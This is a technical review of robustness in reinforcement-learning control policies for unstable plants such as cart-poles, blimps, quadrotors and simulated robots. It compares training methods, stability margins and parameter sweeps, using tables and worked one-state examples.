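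RAPO was compared with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with three methods meant to be more robust than PPO. Inside the training range, RAPO's returns were close to PPO's. Outside it, RAPO's returns declined only modestly, while PPO's collapsed. With domain randomization, returns still declined, but more slowly than PPO's. RARL, which trains against an adversary, gave unstable results, and EPOpt, which concentrates on the worst share of plants, produced overly cautious policies.

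The sweep changed four parameters one at a time, so it covered only 41 of the 14,641 plants in the full grid and none of the 16 corners, where all four parameters are at an extreme. Raising friction above its nominal value did not change the frictional force, so those five settings repeated the nominal test. RAPO's policy therefore works over a wide range of each parameter separately, but it might fail on a robot that is both 20% heavier and 20% weaker.

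In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) trained their policy on the nominal plant alone, using synthetic runs that a generative model steered towards low returns. They then varied masses, gravity, friction or motor strength on five simulated plants, with five training runs per method. Their policy matched or beat six other methods in most of the sweeps. On the cart-pole, however, most methods moved towards failure as the cart got heavier, and theirs declined too.

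Four of the seven methods had the maximum score of 1,000 on this task at the nominal plant, so a tester would have needed the sweep to see any difference in how they handled a heavier cart.

Foffano and colleagues also doubled the training for the methods that don't learn a model of the plant. Some of the resulting policies did worse in the sweeps than before, including a domain-randomized policy on two walking or hopping robots. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the training plant. With the extra training, M2TD3, an algorithm that trains against the worst parameters in a set, matched their method on Walker at the nominal plant and beat it when the parameters changed.

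### Average rank and worst-case rank

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) reports worst-case and average results separately for a suite of simulated robots, so readers can check whether the policy with the best average is also the best on the worst plant. For each robot, the study varied three masses or friction values together over a uniform grid. The ranges were very wide. For example, the torso mass of Ant, a four-legged robot, went from 0.1 to 3.0, with a nominal value of 0.33.

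The table averages the scores of five methods, each trained with ten seeds, over five robots. In each column, 0 is the score of TD3, an ordinary algorithm trained on the nominal plant, and 1 is the score of M2TD3. The two columns have different scales, so only the order of the methods can be compared between them.

| Training method | Worst plant | Average over plants |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
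| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3, nominal plant only | 0 | 0 |
| NR-MDP (adversary disturbs the actions) | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomization had the best average score on all five robots. It had the best worst-case score only on HalfCheetah, where its lead over M2TD3 was not statistically significant. The contrast between the two scores was largest on Ant, where domain randomization scored 1.65 on average but only 0.06 on the worst plant, barely better than ordinary training. RARL had a better worst case than TD3 but a lower average on three of the five robots.

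Methods with better average scores also tended to have better worst-case scores. The rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.6 and 0.8 on every robot, where 1 would mean identical rankings. M2TD3 was always in the top two on both measures. A developer can therefore use the average to reject a poor method, but it is much less useful for choosing between the best ones.

These rankings are also uncertain. On HumanoidStandup, the worst-case scores of M2TD3 and domain randomization differ by about 1, while their spreads are 3.3 and 4.1. Taking the minimum over many plants also biases the worst-case score downward, because it tends to select plants with unlucky runs. If 1,000 plants all had the same true score, the lowest measured score would typically be about three standard errors too low.

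Rankings may not carry over between studies. M2TD3 had the best overall worst-case score in the suite, but Foffano and colleagues measured its nominal return on the one-legged Hopper at 362, compared with 3,280 for their own method. Training lasted 5 million steps in the suite and 1.5 million in the later study, but doubling the later study's training steps did not help M2TD3 on Hopper.

With such wide ranges, a low score on the worst plant may reflect the difficulty of controlling that plant more than a weakness in the policy. Neither column subtracts the best return any policy could achieve on that plant, so the scores don't measure regret. The suite includes an inverted pendulum, the plant closest to the classical stability problem, but these results don't include it.

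### A blimp policy that outlasted its baseline

A learned policy can also be the more robust controller. In *Learning Robust Control Policies for Inverted Pose on Miniature Blimp Robots*, Yang, Hong and Zhang (2026) trained a policy to turn a small blimp upside down and hold it there. A blimp's normal pose, with the gondola underneath, is stable. With the gondola on top, the centre of gravity is above the centre of buoyancy and the blimp tends to roll back, so holding this pose requires feedback.

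The comparison controller used energy shaping, a classical method based on a model of the blimp. Its designers had demonstrated it on this task. Yang and colleagues tuned it for one set of parameters, then varied three parameters in simulation: the extra weight that trims the blimp's buoyancy, the share of this weight mounted opposite the gondola, and the motor gain.

| Parameter varied | Values | Learned policy succeeded | Classical controller succeeded |
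|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight | 5 to 25 g | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Share opposite the gondola | 0.6 to 1.0 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Motor gain | 0.5 to 2.5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All three together | five combinations | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The learned policy failed on only two of the 20 plants, and the classical controller also failed on both. At 5 grams, the centre of gravity was too close to the thrusters for them to produce enough turning moment. At a motor gain of 0.5, each controller briefly got the blimp upside down, but the motors were too weak to keep it there. Probably no policy could have succeeded on either plant, in which case these failures aren't evidence against the learned policy.

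This is good evidence that a learned policy can tolerate large parameter changes, including simultaneous ones, but weaker evidence that learning was responsible. The policy trained with ten different positions of the centre of gravity, while the classical controller was tuned for one. The policy did better when the extra weight or its distribution moved the centre of gravity, but the two controllers did equally well when the motor gain changed. A classical controller designed for the whole range would have been a fairer comparison. The five combinations also didn't include the extremes, as none had a weight below 15 grams or a motor gain below 1.0.

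Yang and colleagues then tested the policy on a real blimp. The policy inverted the blimp with all five arrangements of the extra weight, although the total extra weight varied only from 25 to 27.6 grams. Once the blimp had almost stopped rotating, a conventional controller took over to hold the pose, so these runs tested the learned policy's ability to turn the blimp over more than its ability to stabilise it.

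The hardware tests also included something close to a gain-margin experiment. To compensate for differences from the simulator, Yang and colleagues multiplied the policy's roll torque by a factor between 0.5 and 0.8. The blimp failed to invert at 0.8, only 14% above the 0.7 they chose for later tests. In simulation, by contrast, the policy had succeeded with motor gains from 1.0 to 2.5.

### Mass errors behind a safety filter

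The learned policy in *Learning When to Act* stayed stable on lighter plants where a classical controller failed. It had help from a run-time safety filter, which switches to a linear backup controller when it predicts an unsafe state.

The filter's activity reveals a problem that isn't visible in the success rate. On the nominal cart-pole, the filter intervened in about 0.04% of updates. At 0.7 times the mass, it intervened in 13.9%, and the average time between updates fell by 37%. The policy alone might have failed on this plant. At 1.3 times the mass, the average time between updates was normal. Training with masses randomised by up to 40% removed the sensitivity and barely reduced nominal performance.

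The learned policy also controlled the cart less tightly. On the nominal plant, a measure of the cart's total displacement was about 25 times as large as with the classical controller. This was a tradeoff for updating less often, which was the purpose of the method.

On a simulated quadrotor with 12 states, mass errors of up to 30% did not change the update interval, and the filter never intervened. This result is encouraging for the policy but does not test the filter. At the shortest update interval, the linearised quadrotor with the backup controller has a spectral radius of 1.19, so the backup would not have stabilised it.

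### Delay and loop gain

The sweeps above mostly change masses and motor strength. Delay is harder to handle on an unstable plant, because the state keeps growing before the control input takes effect. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, trained a DDPG policy without delay and compared it with PID and LQR controllers on stable and unstable first-order plants with delays and sticking valves. On its own, the learned policy was sensitive to delay and to changes in the plant.

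A short calculation shows why training without delay can cause this. Take the plant $\dot x(t) = a\,x(t) + u(t-\tau)$ with the policy $u = -kx$. Without delay, any $k$ above $a$ stabilises it, and a larger $k$ removes deviations faster. With delay, the loop is stable only for

$$\tau < \frac{\arccos(a/k)}{\sqrt{k^2 - a^2}}$$

If $a$ is 1 per second, the system stays stable with delays of up to 0.60 seconds at a gain of 2, but only up to 0.15 seconds at a gain of 10. A reward that penalises deviations more than inputs favours the higher gain, and training without delay does not discourage it.

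Wafi reduced the problem with a Smith predictor, which runs a model of the plant and feeds the policy an estimate of what the output would be without the delay. This helped in the configurations tested. But Wafi also warns that a well-behaved output doesn't prove that everything inside the loop is stable, especially for unstable plants. The difference $e$ between the real output and the delayed model's output follows

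$$\dot e = a\,e + d$$

where $d$ is any disturbance at the plant's input. The control input cancels out of this equation, so no policy can stop $e$ from growing. With $a = 0.1$ per second and an initial difference of 0.001, $e$ reaches 1 after 69 seconds. In a shorter test, the loop could look perfectly stable. Wafi's robustness theorem excludes unstable plants because of such hidden modes.

Gain and delay margins would make learned and classical controllers easier to compare, but few studies report them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) lists eight earlier applications or comparisons of reinforcement learning in control, and none uses either margin as a metric. Most measure tracking error, cost or return.

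Their own comparison includes both margins. It tests four learning algorithms and a linear-quadratic controller with integral action on four plants: a system with inverse response, a pair of masses joined by a spring, an underwater vehicle and a real quadrotor. The learned policies' reward is the negative of the classical controller's cost, so all five controllers have the same objective.

Venkataraman and Seiler's aircraft policies scored similarly on the same objective but had very different margins, so a developer has to measure each trained policy's margin separately.

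### Which end of the range fails

If failures always occurred at the same end of a range, testers could concentrate on that end. The table shows where the policies performed worst in several of these sweeps.

| Study and plant | Parameter | Hardest plants |
|---|---|---|
| Barbara and colleagues, cart-pole | pole mass | lightest |
| *Learning When to Act*, cart-pole | mass | lightest |
| Foffano and colleagues, cart-pole | cart mass | heaviest |
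| Yang and colleagues, blimp | extra weight | lightest |
| Yang and colleagues, blimp | motor gain | weakest |

The failures cluster at one end of the parameter range. Which end depends largely on how strong the actuator is relative to the plant, so the plant's weight alone doesn't predict it. A heavier cart responds less to the same force, so the policy's corrections become too weak. The blimp fails for a similar reason, because a low extra weight or a weak motor leaves too little turning moment.

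A lighter pendulum has the opposite problem. At 0.7 times the mass, the same torque accelerates it 43% more, so corrections may overshoot. Long update intervals make this worse because they act like a delay, which lowers the largest gain at which the loop stays stable. This mechanism fits the failures of the classical controller in *Learning When to Act*. It doesn't explain Barbara and colleagues' results with light poles, because in the textbook model the pole's mass doesn't affect how strongly the force on the cart tilts the pole.

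Testing only the two ends of a parameter's range can still miss the worst plant. In the Walker2d sweep, RAPO's policy did worse at 0.6 times the nominal inertia than at 0.5. Kim and Sreenath suggest that their method caused this by concentrating training on difficult plants. Most of these sweeps also change one parameter at a time, so they can't detect a case like the Harrier's, where the worst combination had two parameters near the middle of their ranges.

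### What the scores leave out

A low return doesn't necessarily mean that the loop is unstable, because Walker2d can lose reward by falling over or by walking more slowly. Averaging over seeds adds to the ambiguity. If one of five policies falls immediately and the other four walk normally, the mean return drops by about 20%, as it would if all five walked somewhat more slowly. The first result is much more worrying for anyone who plans to deploy one of the policies.

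A perfect return doesn't prove stability either. Suppose a balancing task gives one point per step for 1,000 steps and ends early if the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians. A run that starts with a tilt of 0.01 radians scores the full 1,000 even if the tilt grows by 0.29% a step. The closed loop is unstable, but a benchmark based on return would rank the controller equal to the best stable one.

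Kim and Sreenath's other experiment shows how much difference counting failures separately makes. A simulated quadrotor had to move a payload on a cable along a set path. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. The harder test doubled both limits and the range of random forces and torques. The table gives the harder test's tracking error, excluding crashed runs, and its crash rate.

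| Method | Error, training range | Error, harder test | Crashes, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

PPO had the lowest error in the training range, 0.1 cm lower than RAPO's, but it crashed in 40% of the harder runs. Its 18.2 cm error in the harder runs excludes the crashed ones, so it understates how badly the policy did. Because the test changed the payload, the cable and the disturbances together, it's unclear which of them caused the crashes.

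RAPO's crash rate of zero is also uncertain. Kim and Sreenath report 20 episodes, and 20 runs without a crash are consistent with a true rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. The published percentages don't quite fit 20 episodes, since 12% of 20 is not a whole number. If the rates came from 100 pooled runs instead, the upper limit for RAPO would be about 3%.

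## Training and design methods that widen the margin, and their price

The one-state example shows the trade-offs of different training objectives. The cost is again the long-run average of $x^2 + 1.85u^2$, and the actuator gain $b$ can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8. The table gives the best policy of the form $u = -kx$ for each of four objectives.

| Training objective | $k$ | Nominal cost | Average cost | Worst cost | Stable for $b$ between |
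|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on the nominal plant | 0.60 | 2.22 | 3.95 | 42.1 | 0.17 and 3.5 |
| Average cost over the set | 0.76 | 2.34 | 3.55 | 20.4 | 0.13 and 2.8 |
| Worst regret in the set | 0.91 | 2.63 | 3.79 | 16.1 | 0.11 and 2.3 |
| Worst cost in the set | 1.10 | 3.24 | 5.06 | 14.4 | 0.09 and 1.9 |

Training on the average cost halves the worst-case cost and raises the nominal cost by only 5%. Training on the worst-case cost reduces it further but leaves the nominal cost 46% above its optimum. Minimising the worst-case regret achieves most of that reduction and raises the nominal cost by 18%.

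The last three policies also lose some robustness outside the parameter set. They all correct more strongly because the hardest plants in the set have weak actuators, and this lowers the upper stability limit. The policy with the lowest worst-case cost becomes unstable at $b = 1.91$, only 6% above the strongest actuator in the set. A delay of one time step destabilises it even on the nominal plant, whereas the original policy tolerates that delay for gains up to 1.67.

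### Randomising the plant

Venkataraman and Seiler widened the margin by multiplying every control input during training by $1 + \delta$, with $\delta$ drawn uniformly between $-c$ and $c$. They tried values of $c$ from 0 to 0.4, with 20 training runs per value on Doyle's plant and 25 on the simplified flexible aircraft. On both plants, the disk margin and the cost rose with $c$, so $c$ lets a developer trade performance for robustness.

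On Doyle's plant, this training must do more than lower the gains. Doyle's controller treats the two states equally in both its filter and its feedback. In continuous time, a controller with this structure stabilises the nominal plant only if $f$ and $d$ are both above 2, so its tolerance $1/(df)$ is below 25% whatever the cost weights. A policy that stays stable with a 40% stronger actuator therefore needs a different structure.

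Randomising actuator gain during training needs no plant model and works both on hardware and in a simulator. With several actuators, each gets its own random factor. For changes that don't act like a change in actuator gain, the developer has to randomise the plant parameters directly.

Fujinami and colleagues analysed what this achieves on linear plants with a fully measured state. They assume the designer estimates the plant's unknown parameters from $N$ recorded experiments. The designer can then treat the estimate as exact (certainty equivalence), minimise the average cost over plants near the estimate (domain randomization), or minimise the worst regret over a confidence set, which contains the true plant with high probability. The table compares upper bounds on the three methods' excess cost, up to constant factors.

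| Design method | Excess cost for large $N$ | Experiments needed before the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | $\mathrm{Tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ | grows as $\lVert P\rVert^{10}$ |
| Domain randomization | $\mathrm{Tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ | grows as $\lVert P\rVert^{11}$, times a power of the actuator strength |
| Worst-case design | $n\,\lVert HF^{-1}\rVert/N$ | grows as $\lVert P\rVert^{4}$ or $1/r^2$, whichever is larger |

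As before, $H$ measures how sharply parameter errors raise the cost, and $F$ measures how much information the data contain about the parameters. $P$ gives the optimal cost and is large for plants that are hard to control, and $n$ is the number of unknown parameters. The radius $r$ must be small enough that any set of plants within $r$ of the true plant includes at least one whose optimal controller stabilises the whole set.

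The excess cost falls as $1/N$ for all three methods, but the constants differ. The trace in the rate for domain randomization adds up the contributions of all the parameters, while the bound for worst-case design multiplies the largest contribution by the number of parameters, $n$. With ten parameters, one contributing 10 and the others 1 each, the trace is 19 and the worst-case design bound uses 100. No algorithm can improve on the rate with the trace, so domain randomization is as efficient as possible when data is plentiful. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that worst-case design is slower in fact, and not only in its bound, but they haven't proved it.

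Worst-case design has the advantage when data are scarce. In one example, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 per step without control, the estimated factor is 1.01, and the cost function penalises input heavily. The controller designed for 1.01 is too weak to stabilise the true plant, so the state diverges. Designing for 1.1 would stabilise it at a cost 29% above the optimum. Designing for 1.8 would also stabilise it, but at 14 times the optimal cost, so an overly wide parameter set can greatly increase the cost.

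The choice of sampling distribution determines the cost of domain randomization. The bound on its excess cost includes the term

$$2\,\mathrm{Tr}(V H)$$

where $V$ is the covariance of the sampled parameters. With no spread this term disappears, but so does the protection against a wrong estimate. Fujinami and colleagues sample uniformly from the confidence set. Since the set shrinks as data accumulate, the extra term falls at the same $1/N$ rate as the estimation error. If a developer kept a fixed range of 25% either way, this term would not shrink, however much data came in.

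The theory's proven data requirement for stabilising the plant is larger for domain randomization than for certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues couldn't rule out that a policy trained on a wide distribution does very badly near the true plant and well elsewhere.

Their simulations were more encouraging. Over 500 random seeds, domain randomization and worst-case design both stabilised a three-state plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomization then converged faster than worst-case design. It also beat certainty equivalence on a nonlinear pendulum when data were scarce.

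Their training algorithm, however, omits every sampled plant that the current policy fails to stabilise, because the cost for such a plant is infinite. It follows the gradient of the average cost over the remaining plants, so an omitted plant doesn't influence training until updates for the others happen to stabilise it.

The policy iteration of Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie avoids this by starting from a policy that stabilises every sampled plant and keeping them all stable. Each update combines the improvements for the individual plants, giving more weight to those with large state variance. In the one-state example with $k = 0.6$, the plant at $b = 0.2$ would have about 16 times the weight of the nominal plant. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie prove that a small enough step keeps the sampled plants stable and reduces the average cost. With an additional assumption about the shape of the cost function,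 the algorithm converges to the best policy for the sample.

The guarantee doesn't extend to plants outside the sample. The test used 50 pendulums with mass and length each varying by up to 25%. A sample of that size has a 60% chance of including no pendulum with both mass and length in the top tenth of their ranges, where the pendulum responds least to torque. The algorithm also requires a stabilising starting policy, which may be hard to find for a wide set of plants.

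### Training on the worst plant

A developer can instead search for the worst plant and train on it. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, present IWOCS (Incremental Worst-Case Search), which works as follows:

1. Train a policy on one plant, together with a critic that predicts its total reward.
2. Combine all the policies trained so far. In each state, find the critic that predicts the lowest reward and apply the policy trained on the same plant.
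3. Search the parameter set for the plant on which this combined controller does worst.
4. Stop if the result there matches the critics' prediction. Otherwise, train a new policy on that plant and repeat.

A critic's predictions are unreliable in states that its plant never reached during training. IWOCS therefore also trains a model for each plant that predicts the next state, and ignores that plant's critic whenever the model's last prediction was far off. If no critic remains, a policy trained with domain randomization takes over.

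Zouitine and colleagues tested IWOCS on six simulated robots in 11 settings, each with two or three uncertain parameters and ten seeds. Scores are normalized as in *RRLS*, so that TD3 scores 0 and, on the worst plant, M2TD3 scores 1. The third column leaves out the two settings with the one-legged Hopper.

| Method | Worst plant | Worst plant, without Hopper | Average over plants |
|---|---|---|---|
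| IWOCS with grid search | 2.04 | 1.22 | 3.13 |
| IWOCS with CMA-ES | 1.88 | 1.08 | 3.01 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Domain randomization | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| RARL | 0.00 | −0.13 | −1.71 |

Most of IWOCS's worst-case lead comes from Hopper. Its worst-case scores there were 6.5 and 4.9 with grid search, but below 0.3 on the four-legged Ant. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that Ant's parameter ranges, which include near-zero mass and friction, made training too noisy. On the inverted pendulum, which is closest to a classical stability problem, IWOCS scored 2.82 and domain randomization 0.15.

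The average score didn't fall, perhaps because the combined controller can use different policies in different states instead of a single compromise policy. One drawback is that all the policies share the 4 or 5 million training steps. The final controller also needs several policies, critics and prediction models, which would make a stability proof much harder.

IWOCS can stop without finding the most robust policy. In four of ten runs on a humanoid, the search returned the plant that the latest policy had just trained on, so the algorithm stopped. In the published results, that policy scored about 15 on this plant after training but only 5.67 in the search that followed, so it is unclear whether training had solved the problem.

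### Why adversarial training becomes too cautious

Many adversarial methods assume that the plant can change at every step. Much of the theory goes further and assumes that an adversary can choose the parameters independently for every state and action. A drone's payload could then be heavy whenever the drone climbs and light whenever it descends. Real payloads don't change this way, but a policy trained to handle such changes performs worse on real drones. IWOCS avoids this by keeping the parameters fixed throughout each run.

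A policy can also become overly cautious, or even unstable, if an adversary always picks the worst of a few sampled plants, because training then follows whichever is most extreme. The samples may still miss a worse plant that lies between them. Kim and Sreenath raise both objections to earlier methods, and their algorithm, RAPO, uses a softer version of the worst case.

RAPO trains on a group of simulated plants and draws the difficult ones more often. If $h_i$ is the critic's estimate of how well the policy does on plant $i$, and $\rho_i$ the plant's original probability, the new probability is

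$$w_i = \frac{\rho_i\, e^{-\beta h_i}}{\sum_j \rho_j\, e^{-\beta h_j}}$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary domain randomization, and as $\beta$ becomes very large, only the worst plant remains. The developer sets $\beta$ indirectly, by limiting how far the new probabilities can move from the original ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

If three equally likely plants have estimated values of 100, 90 and 40, RAPO with $\beta = 0.02$ would draw them with probabilities of 18%, 22% and 60%. This lowers the average value from 77 to 62, while a pure worst-case method would use 40. The KL divergence from the original equal probabilities is 0.15, compared with 1.10 if all the probability went to the worst plant.

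RAPO applies the same softening within each run. When the critic estimates what follows an action, RAPO samples several possible next states and gives more weight to those with low values. The right amount of weighting varies by state and takes a lot of computation to find, so a second network, AdvNet, predicts it. Small prediction errors have little effect because the resulting error in the critic's target grows with the square of the prediction error.

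Kim and Sreenath removed each part in turn and repeated the Walker2d sweep. Removing the reweighting of plants made little difference within 10% of nominal. Farther out, removing either part reduced returns, and removing both reduced them most. However, the version without AdvNet calculated the weighting with a solver that hit its iteration limit before finishing. The comparison therefore shows that AdvNet beats this solver, but not how much the weighting itself contributes.

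RAPO needs extra computation because each training step simulates several plants. A larger KL limit within runs also reduces nominal performance, with a loss that grows at most in proportion to the square root of the limit. Like domain randomization, RAPO does not prove that the policy stabilises a particular plant.

### Enforcing a disk margin during training

Junnarkar and colleagues build such a proof into training. After each reinforcement-learning step, their algorithm checks whether the new network provably has the required disk margin and, if not, replaces it with a nearby one that does.

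The check uses quadratic constraints to describe both the activation functions and the uncertainty at the plant's input. Finding the nearest network that passes is harder because the matrix inequality multiplies the network's weights by the proof's unknowns. A change of variables removes most of these products and makes the problem convex. The algorithm then uses the proof from the convex problem's solution to find a network whose weights are close to the original weights.

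The test system was a cart carrying a flexible rod. The required disk margin of 0.353 covers gain factors from 0.70 to 1.43, phase shifts of up to 20 degrees, and combinations of smaller changes in both. The table gives approximate mean rewards over three training runs, out of a maximum of 4,000.

| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained neural networks (two types) | none | 3,000 |
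| Neural network with enforced margin | 0.353 | 2,250 |
| Linear controller with enforced margin | 0.353 | 1,500 |

The guarantee reduces the neural network's reward by a quarter, but that reward is still 50% higher than the linear controller's with the same guarantee. Some of the loss may come from the method rather than the margin. The proof is conservative because it replaces each neuron with bounds, and Junnarkar and colleagues had to halve the learning rate to keep training stable. They also don't report the margins of the unconstrained networks, so the improvement in robustness is unknown.

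The proof uses a model with a rigid rod, while the simulated rod was flexible. Engineers often design with a simpler model, so this mismatch is realistic, but the guaranteed margin applies only to the rigid model. It would cover the simulated plant only if the rod's flexibility had no more effect than the changes the margin allows at the input.

### Letting the network react only to surprises

In the Youla parameterization, the stability guarantee comes from what the learned system receives as input. A base controller already stabilises the plant, and an observer uses a model to predict each measurement. The learned system receives the prediction errors, which Barbara and colleagues call "surprises". The plant's input is the base controller's output plus the learned correction.

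For the one-state plant, let the base controller be $-0.6x$ and the learned correction $\tilde u$, so $u = -0.6x + \tilde u$. The observer assumes $b = 1$ and predicts that the next state will be $1.1x + u$. The surprise is then

$$\tilde y(t) = x(t) - 1.1\,x(t-1) - u(t-1) = (b-1)\,u(t-1) + w(t-1)$$

When $b$ really is 1, the surprise is just the last disturbance. The learned part can't influence its own input, so no feedback loop passes through it. As long as it is stable by itself, it can't destabilise the plant. Barbara and colleagues use a type of recurrent network that is stable for every setting of its weights, so ordinary gradient training works without a projection step.

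For linear plants, this structure can also represent every controller that gives the kind of stability they require, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any good policy of that kind. The same is true for nonlinear plants with a fully measured state. In both cases the proof assumes that:

- under the base controller, any two runs with the same inputs converge, and small input changes have small effects;
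- the observer has the same two properties;
- the observer reproduces the plant exactly when there are no disturbances and it starts in the correct state.

These assumptions guarantee less for nonlinear plants with incomplete measurements. Barbara and colleagues construct a one-state plant that satisfies the assumptions but, under a constant disturbance, settles into different trajectories depending on where it starts. The trajectories stay bounded, within a distance that depends on the size of the disturbance.

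The last assumption fails whenever the plant's parameters differ from the model's. In the one-state example, the learned part then influences its own input through the term $(b-1)\,u(t-1)$, which closes a new feedback loop. The loop is still stable if the learned part amplifies signals by less than a certain factor:

| Actuator gain error | Largest safe amplification |
|---|---|
| up to 10% | 6.9 |
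| up to 25% | 2.6 |
| up to 50% | 1.1 |

Robustness therefore limits how strongly the network can react. The limit matters little in this example, because the correction $\tilde u = -0.5\,\tilde y$ needs an amplification of only 0.5 to turn the base controller into $u = -1.1x$, the best policy when input is not penalized. On other plants the limit could exclude the best policies. Barbara and colleagues reduce this problem by placing fixed filters before and after the network, so that it can react more strongly at frequencies where the model is accurate.

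On the cart-pole, the limit barely reduced performance. But the developer must supply a model, an observer and a stabilising controller before training starts, and many people use reinforcement learning because they lack one of these.

### Identifying the plant while running

A fixed policy has to compromise between plants, but a controller that works out which plant it has might not. Adaptive control has pursued this idea since the 1960s. Vernade and colleagues explain a standard version, model-reference adaptive control. The engineer specifies a reference model with the desired behaviour, and the controller adjusts its gains to reduce the difference $e$ between the plant's state and the model's:

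$$\Theta_{k+1} = \Theta_k - \Gamma\,\omega_k\, B^\top P\, e_k$$

Here $\Theta$ is the error in the gains, $\omega$ contains the signals they multiply, $\Gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation, $B$ describes how the inputs act on the plant, and $P$ comes from a Lyapunov function. The ideal gains cancel out of the update, so it can be computed without them. But the method assumes that such gains exist and that $B$ is known. A reversed actuator would violate the second assumption.

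In their demonstration, the damping of a simulated joint drops a hundredfold halfway through the run. The gains change rapidly, and the joint keeps following its target. They also combine the two approaches on Half-Cheetah, where reinforcement learning chooses the movements and adaptive control tracks them at the joints. They report high performance and continual adaptation.

The joint in the demonstration is stable on its own before and after the change, so the controller had no deadline for adapting. With an unstable plant, the controller has to find the right gains while the actuator can still bring the state back. For example, without control, a one-metre pole that starts at rest with a tilt of 1 degree reaches 10 degrees in just under a second. A controller that samples 100 times a second gets about 95 measurements in that time. The classical guarantees mostly cover long-run behaviour,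 so an adaptive controller can satisfy them even if the state strays far from its target along the way.

Adaptation has much more time to work when the plant is just past the stability limit. At $b = 0.16$, the state of the one-state loop with $u = -0.6x$ takes 577 steps to grow tenfold. Adaptation is therefore most promising when wear slowly carries a plant over the limit, and least promising after a sudden large change.

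Even with enough time, the data may not determine the right response. If the closed-loop factor rises from 0.5 to 1.004, $b$ may have fallen to 0.16, or the plant's own growth factor may have risen from 1.1 to 1.604. Under $u = -0.6x$, both plants produce the same data. If input use is not penalised, the best gain for the weak actuator is $k = 6.9$, but on the other plant this gain makes deviations grow more than fivefold per step. A more cautious $k = 1.6$ stabilises both. To tell the plants apart, the controller has to vary its input independently of the state, which temporarily makes control worse.

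Vernade and colleagues note that many adaptive controllers track their targets well without fully identifying the plant. This works when all the plants that fit the data need similar control. It fails for pairs of plants like those of Zeng and colleagues, which no single gain stabilises and which take at least a million samples to tell apart. One state in that example triples at every step, so without the right control a deviation grows about 59,000-fold in the first ten steps.

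A recurrent policy can learn to adapt without an explicit update rule if training covers many plants. But memory alone doesn't make the policy safe. The LSTM had memory and still failed on light poles. Adaptation can reduce how much a controller has to compromise between plants, but the controller still needs a way to keep the plant stable while it adapts.

### Repairing a policy that failed a test

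When a test finds a plant that the policy can't handle, the simplest repair is to add that plant to the training set and continue training. IWOCS does something similar but trains a new policy for each failure. If the failure is an inadequate disk margin, the projection step of Junnarkar and colleagues could also correct a trained network of the right form, changing its weights as little as the method allows. The policy would probably then need further training to recover some of the lost reward.

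Repairing a policy for one plant can also make it fail on plants it passed before. Suppose the policy $u = -0.6x$ fails a test at $b = 0.16$. Raising the gain $k$ from 0.6 to 0.7 stabilizes this plant, but it lowers the upper stability limit on $b$ from 3.5 to 3.0. A developer who retested only the failed plant wouldn't notice that the policy now fails at $b = 3.4$.

If the required range runs from 0.16 to 3.4, no value of $k$ will work, because the weakest actuator needs $k$ above 0.625 and the strongest needs it below 0.618. Each repair would move the failure to the other end of the range, and repeated retraining could look like slow progress on a problem with no solution. The developer would have to narrow the range, for example with tighter actuator tolerances, or use a controller that adapts.
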